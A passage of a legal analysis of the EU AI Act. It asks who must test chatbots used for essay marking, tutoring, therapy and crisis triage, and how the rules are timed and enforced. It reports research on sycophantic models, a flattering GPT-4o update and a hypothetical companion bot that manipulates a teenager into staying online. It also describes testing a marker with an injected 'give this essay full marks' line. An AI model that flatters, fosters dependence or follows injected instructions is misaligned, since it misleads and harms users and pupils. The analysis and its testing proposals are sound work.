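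Their concern is reasonable, but the legal basis is weaker. Article 25 covers changes to high-risk systems, not models, so Hacker and Holweg apply it by analogy, relying on a recital for support, and accept that neither reading can be ruled out. They also extend the rule on names to models. A company would become a model provider if it gave its staff a chatbot named after itself, such as "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it called the chatbot "UnicornGPT". A school that named its chatbot after itself would therefore take on a model provider's duties, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's focus on significant changes to the model.

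The stricter approach also matters less for marking and therapy, because the high-risk rules can already cover the danger that worries Hacker and Holweg. For example, a clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot to treat depression can become the provider of a high-risk system because of that purpose. Hacker and Holweg's proposal would add most where the adapted chatbot is not high-risk, as with many companion apps.

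### National school programmes

Estonia and Greece have both chosen an existing product for their schools, ChatGPT Edu, the education edition of ChatGPT. In February 2025, OpenAI and the Estonian government announced that tenth and eleventh graders would get it under a national programme called AI Leap, which began that September. Also in September, the Greek government and OpenAI agreed to pilot it in secondary schools. In both countries, OpenAI supplies the chatbot under its own brand, and teachers and pupils use it.

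As long as pupils only ask for explanations and teachers only plan lessons, neither programme gives the chatbot a listed use. On the declared-purpose view, nobody then has a high-risk provider's duties. If marking final coursework became part of the programme, whoever made that decision would be the provider. That could be a ministry or the body that runs the programme, either of which would be better able to test a marking system than a single school. If a school introduced marking on its own, the school would have those duties.

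Under paragraph 12, the duties could fall on OpenAI from the start, depending on whether its materials for ChatGPT Edu consistently exclude the listed education uses. Because this edition is made for schools, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it never considered grading, but the edition's materials are also an obvious place to forbid it.

In Germany, by contrast, FWU, the media institute of the German states, built a chatbot for schools around language models from several suppliers. Teachers and pupils access the models through this chatbot, which the public sector named telli.

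FWU therefore looks like the provider of telli under the Act's ordinary definition, so Article 25 isn't needed to make it one. One could also argue that the states are the provider, because the definition covers public bodies that have a system developed and put it into service under their own name. Either way, telli is high-risk on the declared-purpose view only if its provider offers it for a listed use. Under paragraph 12, the provider would have to exclude those uses consistently, just as OpenAI would for ChatGPT. By building its own chatbot, the public sector gained more control over how it works but also took on the risk of failing to exclude those uses properly.

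A teacher could still change telli's purpose by setting up an assistant in it to mark final essays. If telli's instructions ruled this out, the school would be in the same position as an Estonian school that did this with ChatGPT, except that it would request documentation from a public institute instead of an American company.

### Health services and therapy apps

The provider of a therapy product tends to be easier to identify, because companies usually build these products for a defined purpose and sell them under their own names. In England, patients can refer themselves to many of the National Health Service's talking-therapy services through a chatbot called Limbic Access. Limbic developed and named the chatbot, and the services use it to collect information before a clinician assesses the patient. The AI Act does not apply in England, but if Limbic sold the chatbot in the EU, it would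 be the provider on both views.

A health service could still become the provider. Suppose a product like this was a class IIa medical device, and so already high-risk, and a clinic began using it to decide which callers to a crisis line needed help first. If the original assessment had not covered this use, the clinic would become the provider through substantial modification under (b) rather than under (c), which applies only to systems that were not high-risk before.

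Researchers at Dartmouth College, an American university, built the chatbot Therabot by adapting existing language models, named it and ran it in their own trial. A European university that did this would normally be the provider. However, Schnurr notes that the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If the university's clinic kept treating patients with the chatbot after the trial, the exemption would no longer apply.

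The hardest case is a clinic that adapts a general-purpose chatbot itself. Suppose the clinic that sorts overnight messages from people in distress runs a crisis service and has saved an instruction telling the chatbot to put the most urgent messages first. On the declared-purpose view, the clinic has turned an ordinary chatbot into a high-risk triage system and become its provider, even though it has not developed a model or bought a triage product and its staff may think of the instruction as a convenience. Under paragraph 12, the chatbot's maker would be the provider if it had sold the chatbot for every purpose without excluding triage.

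The table compares these arrangements. The entries in its last two columns hold if the system is used for a high-risk purpose, such as emergency triage or marking final coursework, and no research exemption applies.

| Arrangement | Who supplied, adapted and named it | Who uses it | Provider on the declared-purpose view | Provider under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu in Estonia and Greece | OpenAI supplied and named it | Teachers and pupils | Whoever made marking an established use, unless OpenAI offers it for marking | OpenAI, unless it consistently excludes marking |
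| telli in Germany | Several companies supplied the models; FWU built the product for the states | Teachers and pupils | FWU or the states if they offer it for marking, otherwise the school | FWU or the states, unless they consistently exclude marking |
| A self-referral chatbot such as Limbic Access, if sold in the EU | Its maker developed and named it | Health services and patients | The maker, unless a health service substantially modifies it | The same |
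| A chatbot such as Therabot, if a European university clinic used it for regular treatment | Researchers adapted existing models and named the chatbot | The clinic and its patients | The university | The university |
| A general-purpose chatbot with a crisis service's own triage instruction | An AI company supplied and named it; the clinic wrote the instruction | Clinic staff | The clinic, unless the company offers it for triage | The company, unless it consistently excludes triage |

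## Who must test the chatbot, and who is able to

The provider of a high-risk chatbot must show that it works before anyone relies on it. To test a chatbot that marks essays, the provider needs essays that people have already marked, access to the model, and knowledge of how teachers will use the results. A school has the essays and the knowledge but not the model, and the chatbot's maker often has only the model. The AI Act gives duties to the model's maker, the system's provider and the deployer, including some that the responsible organisation cannot carry out alone.

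### What the model's maker must document and test

Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file for the authorities that covers training, testing and evaluation results. They must also give a shorter set of information to companies that want to build on the model, to help them understand its abilities and limits and meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results. A start-up building a marking tool could therefore receive everything in the annex and still not know how often the model gives the same essay two different marks.

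The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model makers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to give builders any further information they need on request, normally within 14 days. The start-up could ask how consistent the model is, but the maker may never have tested that on school essays.

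Article 55 adds testing duties for the makers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this class. Makers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

The code names four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Poor tutoring does not resemble any of these. Harmful manipulation mainly concerns strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot that mishandles one frightened teenager's message.

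Bad replies to users in a crisis are easier to classify as a systemic risk. The code requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it specifies, and it gives risks to public mental health as an example. Many people could also be affected. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the time, that was more than a million people a week. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker chatbot can also mishandle a suicidal message. A company could therefore argue that the risk is serious but not systemic.

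If the company treated crisis replies as a systemic risk, the code would require it to decide who inside the company is responsible for them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company would also have to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

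Outsiders can check little of this. Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned in an open letter, which Uuk summarised in November, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims such as evaluation results.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must show

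The provider has to test the finished product for its particular use. Under Article 9, it must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must then test the system against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which is relevant to almost any school product.

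Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no figures. A provider could decide that a marking tool is accurate enough if nine in ten of its marks fall within one mark of an experienced teacher's. Another provider could choose a weaker standard for the same exam, and both would have to justify their choices in the technical documentation.

Article 10 requires providers to check the quality of their training, validation and test data and to look for bias. The remaining requirements concern documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers and human oversight. Oversight must work in practice, so the provider has to design the tool to help teachers notice errors and avoid accepting its marks out of habit.

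For all uses in education, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself under Article 43, so no outside body examines the essay marker before it reaches the classroom. The same is true of a crisis-triage chatbot that is not a medical device. A therapy chatbot in class IIa or higher needs a notified body, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear that a device which also falls under Annex III follows the device procedure. Outside scrutiny is therefore uneven, because a mistake in ranking suicidal messages can be at least as dangerous as one in an exercise for mild depression.

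Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after release. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin, so providers will have to design much of their monitoring without the guidance.

### What schools and clinics must do as deployers

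A school that buys a marking tool from a company has much lighter duties and does not have to measure the tool's accuracy. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the tool works. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell pupils that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If the school has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authority.

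Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty covers bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services, including state schools and probably many private schools and clinics. It applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, so a public hospital would not have to make this assessment for a therapy chatbot that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

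The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. A school could complete it without testing the chatbot on any essays. The assessment is still useful because the school must decide before the first exam what a pupil can do about a wrong mark.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which the AI Office developed with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems. An explanatory notice covers who must carry out the assessment and when, and how it relates to the provider's duties.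 Deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to their market surveillance authority. The Digital Omnibus lets them reuse relevant parts of a data-protection assessment.

Deployers may also rely on the provider's assessment or an earlier assessment of a similar case, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* shows. This would spare a small school from writing its own from scratch, but a provider's assessment for an average school may overlook a school where half the pupils write in their second language. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty more generally for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

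### Flattery, dependence and suicidal statements

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system behave as people intend. No article of the AI Act requires alignment, although the word appears in a recital about systemic risks and in the list of documents for the most capable models. A chatbot's behaviour matters legally only if it creates a risk or an error that a legal duty covers.

Whether a provider must test for flattery depends on what the chatbot is used for. If a marking tool gives a higher score because the pupil wrote "my teacher loved this essay" at the top, its marks are inaccurate and Article 15 applies. The high-risk rules don't require the provider of a tutoring chatbot to test whether it praises wrong proofs, as long as the Commission is right that tutoring falls outside Annex III.

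Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk therapy device should consider the health risk of encouraging dependence, and would have to do so for adults as well as children. The provider of a companion app that is not high-risk has no such duty. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation may apply to the app, but it does not specify what to measure before release.

A triage system that ranks an urgent suicidal message as routine has failed at its main task, so accuracy testing covers that failure directly. But if the maker of a general assistant has ruled out every listed high-risk use, Articles 9 to 15 do not require it to test how the assistant replies to a suicidal user. Article 55 requires such testing only if the maker or the AI Office treats those replies as a systemic risk.

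A weaker duty applies to every AI system. In another CERRE paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) notes that EU product law requires providers to inform the authorities if they have reason to believe their system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty could apply to a general assistant after reports of dangerous replies, but it does not require the provider to look for the problem beforehand.

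Companies have commercial reasons to test for bad crisis replies, and several do. They have weaker commercial reasons to test for flattery, because people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In their experiments, participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A provider that tested its chatbot mainly through satisfaction scores could therefore make it more flattering.

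### What tests on models have found

For *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang of the American testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 school essays on a six-point scale, without showing it any marked examples. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.8 points, while human markers gave 3.7. It scored essays by Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human markers did, and those by white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower. The researchers could not explain the difference.

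Harsh marking is easy to correct, since a school could add 0.9 points to every mark. The difference between groups is more worrying because that correction would not remove it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its scores are little guide to how harshly a current one marks. The method is still sound, and a provider with the essays could repeat it on any new model in a few hours.

The Estonian study of school-leaving essays, published in 2026, is more encouraging. It turned the official marking criteria into instructions for language models and compared the models' marks with those of human panels. The automated marks were broadly comparable to the human ones and tended to fall within the human range. The study used trial exams from whole national cohorts, which no single school could have supplied.

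**Tutoring.** *TutorBench* (2025), from the company Scale AI, tests 16 leading models on 1,490 examples of high-school and advanced high-school work. The models had to adapt an explanation to a confused student, give feedback on the student's work or offer a useful hint. Another model graded each reply against criteria experts had written for that example. No model scored above 56 percent, although some could solve very hard problems themselves. Newer models have outperformed those tested, so the figure is a poor guide to tutors on sale now, but the results show why a provider cannot take a high maths score as evidence of good teaching.

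**Crisis conversations.** Many early tests used single questions. McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each, and compared the answers with 13 clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. The chatbots avoided direct answers to the riskiest questions but were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The study appeared in 2025, and all three companies have since replaced the models.

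Long conversations are harder for chatbots to handle safely. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. That December, Anthropic published figures for its own models. Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages with clear signs of risk, but in only 86 percent of longer test conversations and 70 percent of real conversations that it continued from older Claude models. The previous model, Opus 4.1, scored 56 percent and 36 percent on the two longer tests.

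These scores are also too old to rank current models, and the newer model did much better than the older one. But a clinic that tested only single messages would have thought both models nearly perfect. Anthropic ran the tests itself and decided what counted as appropriate, and experts differ on that judgement. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's replies in difficult mental-health conversations in October 2025, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A provider of a crisis chatbot would have to settle such disagreements before it could set a threshold under Article 9.

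### A school builds an essay marker

Suppose a secondary school saves an instruction that makes a general-purpose chatbot mark final history essays out of 20. The chatbot's maker has consistently ruled out using it for marking, so the school is the provider. The table lists what the school would have to test or show, and who has what the school needs to do so.

| Duty | What the school must test or show | Data and access it needs | Who has them |
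|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | What could go wrong for pupils, and how serious it would be | Knowledge of the exam and of the model's known failures | The school knows the exam; the maker knows the failures |
| Training data (Article 10) | Where the data came from and how its quality and biases were checked | Records of the model's training | Only the maker |
| Bias (Articles 4a and 10) | Whether groups of pupils get lower marks for equally good work | Hundreds of marked essays, with pupils' characteristics | A ministry or exam board; a single school has too few |
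| Accuracy (Article 15) | How closely the marks match those of experienced teachers | Essays that two teachers have marked independently | The school or an exam board |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Whether a repeated request, new wording or a hidden instruction in an essay changes the mark | Repeated access to one fixed version of the chatbot | The school can run the test; the maker controls the version |
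| Records (Article 12) | What the system did when it produced a disputed mark | Logs from the chatbot and from the model's servers | The school has some; the maker has the rest |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whether teachers notice wrong marks | Teachers' time and some deliberately wrong marks | The school |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Whether marks drift or appeals increase | Results over several years and notice of changes to the model | The school has the results; the maker knows of the changes |

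The school can run several of these tests itself. Two history teachers could mark 100 old essays independently, and the school could then check whether the chatbot's marks differ from the teachers' marks more than the teachers' marks differ from each other. It could submit each essay five times to measure consistency. It could also paste "give this essay full marks" into the middle of a weak essay, since a pupil will almost certainly try this.

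Bias is much harder to test. Suppose that the gap between the chatbot's mark and the teacher's varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 2 marks, and that the school wants to know whether the chatbot marks one of two equally large groups half a mark too low. With the usual statistical settings (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference), the number of essays it needs from each group is:

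2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 251

A school with 120 final-year pupils, 60 in each group, would need more than four years of exams. If one group were a minority of ten pupils a year, the school would need about 25 years. A single school could not detect a difference as small as the one in the ETS study, though such a difference could still deprive some pupils of a university place.

Data protection is a further obstacle, because the school needs sensitive personal data to compare marks by ethnic origin or disability. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, lets the provider of a high-risk system use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The school must protect the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It may not pass the data to anyone else, so it could analyse the data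 on its own computers but could not send it to the chatbot's maker.

The row on training data is the most awkward. Under the amended Article 10, a system that uses "techniques involving the training of AI models" needs training data of sufficient quality, while other systems need only good test data. One could argue that the school has to check only its test essays because it has trained nothing itself, but its marking tool plainly depends on a trained model. If the training data requirement applies, the school cannot comply without records that the maker probably regards as trade secrets. The maker may also have freed itself from any duty to help by ruling out high-risk use.

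The school would also have to write the technical documentation. The Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form, but the EU definition of such companies generally excludes bodies under public control. A state school with 60 staff would therefore probably have to use the full version, while a start-up of the same size could use the simplified one.

### When the model changes after the test

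All these results apply to one version of the chatbot, and its provider can change it later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. A school that had finished testing its marking tool the day before the update would then have been using a version it had not tested. OpenAI later explained that its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process.

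Companies also test new versions on some of their users. A provider may send randomly chosen users to an updated model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, as Schnurr describes in his CERRE paper on changes to AI systems. Two teachers at the same school could then mark work with different models at the same time and have no way of knowing.

A company that sells a marking tool can plan for updates in its first conformity assessment. Article 43 expressly allows this for systems that keep learning after release. The company might state in its documentation that it will replace the model twice a year, test each new model on the same 2,000 essays, and keep the old version if the new one agrees less with teachers' marks. A school that depends on someone else's chatbot can make the same plan, but it can keep the old version only if the maker still offers it.

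If a change does require a new conformity assessment, the provider may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This is more useful for a new filter or button than for a new model, because nobody can easily tell which of the model's abilities have stayed the same.

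Updating one AI system can also cause problems in others that use its output. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk and others use that score to adjust anaesthesia and alarms. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the others now receive scores unlike those they were tested on and may perform worse. A mental-health service could face the same problem if one chatbot summarised messages and another ranked the summaries by urgency. If the first chatbot's maker improved it, the second might start missing emergencies.

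The simplest remedy is for makers to offer fixed versions and give notice before they withdraw them. Many already do this for developers who use their programming interfaces, but less often for ordinary chat products. Makers can object that an old version may have security flaws or give worse replies to users in crisis than the new one. Given how much Claude improved between two versions, a clinic might be wrong to insist on the version it had tested.

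### Standards that are not ready

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical steps. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the drafters of the risk-management standard had finished their text in December and sent it to the Commission before a public enquiry. A revised scope was still awaiting approval. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it expressly considers vulnerable people.

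The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in July, citing the delay in standards as one reason. Schnurr reports that companies building on AI models are already asking their suppliers to clarify the high-risk duties, and that the missing standards make this harder.

The delay does not change the procedure for an essay marker, because the provider may assess its own system with or without a standard. Without one, however, the system is not presumed to comply. The delay could change the procedure for a companion app that reads emotions from a user's voice. Under Article 43, the provider of such a system can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

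The draft standard on risk management covers a broad range of products and services, so even the finished version is unlikely to settle the hardest choices, such as how far a chatbot's history mark may differ from a teacher's or how long a test conversation about suicide should be. Exam boards and clinicians would have to work out those figures.

### Proposals for sharing the work

Hacker and Holweg propose that the model's maker test the base model with standard benchmarks and publish the results, and that whoever adapts the model test the adapted version in the setting where it will be used. They also want joint tests of base and adapted models and a shared database of models and modifications. To decide what to test first, they recommend failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how serious, how frequent and how hard to detect they are. By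 that measure, a small bias against one group of pupils deserves more attention than an absurd mark that any teacher would notice.

The split makes sense for essay marking, since only the school knows its marking scheme. But Hacker and Holweg also want to use it to allocate blame. If the base model behaves well under standard conditions, they think it reasonable to attribute a fault to the organisation that adapted it. Yet Anthropic's figures suggest that a model could pass a standard test of single messages and then fail in a long conversation at a clinic, even though the clinic had changed nothing that caused the failure. The rule would be fair only if the standard tests covered conversations as long as those users have.

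Schnurr proposes that suppliers tell providers how well their model performs on average, how much its performance varies, what makes it worse and how they tested it. Suppliers would also report updates and faults without being asked, and answer providers' specific questions. If a mark from a marking tool is disputed, for example, the answer could include logs from the model's servers, which a provider that uses a programming interface typically cannot see.

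He adds several limits, because vague requests could overwhelm a supplier with thousands of customers. Each request should relate to a particular duty, and suppliers should be able to justify sharing less about an input that hardly affects the risk. A supplier should have to help only if it has a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Where a chatbot company builds on another company's model, information would then pass along the chain of contracts, and the school would not have to find and negotiate with every supplier. This is more practical, but any company in the chain can delay the answer or leave something out.

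Trade secrets are the other main objection. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show sensitive material, such as training data records, to a regulator or a trusted private body, which would confirm to the provider that it is in order. This could solve the school's problem with Article 10. He concedes that the Act provides no separate legal basis for this, since it requires the supplier to help the provider. A contract could bring in a private body, but giving the information to a regulator instead of the provider would need official guidance.

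Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that Parliament's negotiators had provisionally agreed in March to extend the cooperation duties to model makers and to penalise breaches. The final Digital Omnibus names AI models among the supplies that need a written agreement. Such an agreement can oblige a model maker to hand over its test results, but this doesn't help if the maker never ran the tests.

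*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* relies on four principles to divide these duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These principles conflict in the case of the essay marker. The school controls the use and benefits from it, but the maker is far more capable of testing the model and can easily foresee that teachers will mark with it. Giving most weight to control puts the duties on the school, as the declared-purpose view does, while giving most weight to capability favours paragraph 12.

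A ministry or exam board could do much of the work for both. It could collect several thousand essays, have two teachers mark each one, and test every chatbot that schools want to use. The Estonian study shows that tests on this scale are possible. The essays would have to stay secret, because a model trained on them would score well without marking any better. The ban on sharing sensitive data would make it hard to pool pupils' characteristics from many schools. The board would also need each maker to provide a fixed version of its chatbot and to announce the next version early enough for the board to test it before the exam season.

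## Which rules apply before December 2027, and who enforces them

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the part of the AI Act that contains the classification rule in Article 6, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Until that part applies, no chatbot is legally high-risk, and a school that marks final essays with ChatGPT cannot become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Other parts of the Act and data-protection law already apply to chatbots.

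### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the final text took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Cooley calculates that the rules for Annex III uses, such as marking and crisis triage, were delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for therapy chatbots that are medical devices were delayed by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

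The European Parliament and Council justify the delay on the grounds that standards and guidance were late and national authorities were set up slowly, which would have made compliance much more expensive. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

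This is a good reason to spare a small company, which might otherwise design a test procedure for its essay-marking tool and have to redo it a year later, but a weaker reason to spare a large AI company that already tests its models.

Eurochild and the other signatories of its letter opposed any delay for systems that children are likely to use. Pupils who take their final exams in summer 2027 will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable. The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless the legislators amend the Act a second time.

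### Bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 has banned certain AI practices since 2 February 2025, regardless of a system's risk class. It applies to those who use a system as well as those who sell it, so a school or clinic can breach it. Article 5 bans emotion recognition in schools, but two of its other bans matter more for companion chatbots.

Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability in a way that distorts behaviour and meets the same test for harm, even if no deceptive technique is used.

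Suppose a companion chatbot tells a 14-year-old boy every night, when he wants to log off, that it will be lonely without him, because the company found that such messages keep users talking. Point (b) fits this case better, because age is one of the listed vulnerabilities. An authority would still have to show that the messages changed the boy's behaviour and that the harm, such as months of lost sleep, was significant.

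If the user were a lonely adult, the authority might be able to rely only on point (a). The company could reply that it trained the chatbot to be warm and never chose to manipulate anyone. Under Recital 29, a provider need not intend the harm, but the word "purposefully" in the article suggests that someone must at least have chosen the technique. A tutoring chatbot that gives away answers is very unlikely to breach either ban, even if its users learn less.

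Therapy also involves influencing people, sometimes against their first inclination. Recital 29 therefore allows for lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. A company that calls its app a wellness product to avoid medical law would find it harder to rely on this exception.

Two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans matter to schools because a pupil could use a general chatbot's image generator to make a fake nude image of a classmate. A provider breaches the bans if it intends such output, or if the output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards against it are inadequate.

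That wording gives the declared-purpose view modest support in the dispute over intended purpose. The legislators treated intended purpose and foreseeable output as separate grounds for these bans, but added no foreseeability test to Annex III. The support is only modest because they reached their deal on 7 May, before the Commission published paragraph 12.

### Disclosure and staff training

Under Article 50, a chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). An adult who opens ChatGPT can tell that it is AI, but a patient who finds a chat window called "Anna" on a clinic's website may not. Under Recital 132, providers should also consider age and disability if a system is meant for vulnerable groups, so a tutor for seven-year-olds needs a plainer notice than an office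 assistant.

The provider must give this information by the first interaction. Article 50 does not require the regular reminders that New York requires of companion services. The article probably does little against emotional dependence, since people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect. Chatbots on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark may not help teachers identify essays written by AI, because a pupil who retypes or rewrites the text may well remove it.

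The AI literacy duty applies directly to schools and clinics. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI. They do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin expects organisations to document their training, not certify each employee. A school that gives teachers a chatbot should therefore at least explain to them what the chatbot gets wrong. The duty covers staff and others who operate the system for the school, but not the pupils who learn with it.

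The separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but makers of models released before that month have until August 2027 to comply.

### Data protection and the Replika case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any chatbot that processes personal data, high-risk or not. The Italian data protection authority's action against the companion app Replika shows what GDPR enforcement can achieve and how long it can take.

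Replika lets users create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Its maker, Luka, presented it as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and learn to cope with stress, according to Garante privacy's decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). On 2 February 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, urgently ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because Replika gave replies unsuitable for children. Luka then blocked the app in Italy.

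In June 2023, the authority agreed to suspend the order on six conditions, including an age check at registration, a plan to keep out under-18s and a way to report inappropriate replies. Luka said it had introduced a 24-hour wait for anyone who entered an age below 18, so that a child could not immediately try again with a different date of birth. It also said it would ask users to confirm their age if they mentioned in conversation that they were minors.

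The €5 million fine followed in April 2025, more than two years after the block. Luka had said that Replika was not for minors, but in February 2023 it had no way to check users' ages. The authority also found the age checks Luka added later deficient, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *AI*. The disclaimer therefore did not help Luka, although a consistent one can be enough under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines.

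Luka argued that it did not collect sensitive data, because users volunteered it in conversation and so gave explicit consent. This argument is weak, since someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide attempt may not know what the company will do with that information. But the infringements the EDPB lists do not include Article 9 of the GDPR, which protects health data. The fine therefore does not appear to rest on this point, and the case leaves unsettled whether volunteering sensitive data counts as explicit consent, an important question for therapy chatbots.

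The authority also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's model, according to Garante privacy's May 2025 press statement, *AI*. Luka's appeal against the fine was still pending in May 2026 and might succeed. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the same authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The urgent block has arguably protected Italian children more than either fine.

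### Chatbots released before the deadline

Some chatbots will stay outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system released before the relevant deadline only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The bans in Article 5 apply to these chatbots either way.

If a company first sold a marking chatbot in September 2026 and has updated it every month since, the updates before 2 December 2027 do not affect its exemption, but any later update could end it if it counts as a significant change. The Digital Omnibus does not define that term. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also uses that phrase to summarise the rule.

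Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant design change, because it can change how accurately the chatbot marks students' work and so affect compliance. A minor fix, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, would not count. A company that replaces the model twice a year would probably lose the exemption by the middle of 2028.

Small updates are harder to judge because they can add up to a significant change. An authority could compare the current version with the one from December 2027 instead of judging each update alone. This is more sensible, but neither the article nor the recital requires it.

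The exemption also covers copies sold later. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a "type and model", it may keep selling others as long as the design stays the same. A company could sell its marking chatbot to one school in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. It would also have a reason to keep an old model even if a newer one marked better. The Omnibus delayed the rules by 16 months, but for some products the effect could last longer, because companies can claim the exemption for every system released in those months.

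Providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if a system's design never changes. A state school that awards qualifications probably counts as a public authority, although Article 111 does not define the term. It is less clear whether a private school with public funding does.

The 2030 deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities covers only systems already on the market, because the sentence that sets it belongs to a paragraph about those systems. Cooley presents it as an extended deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities, which the text does not support. A marking tool first released in January 2028 must comply from its release, whoever buys it.

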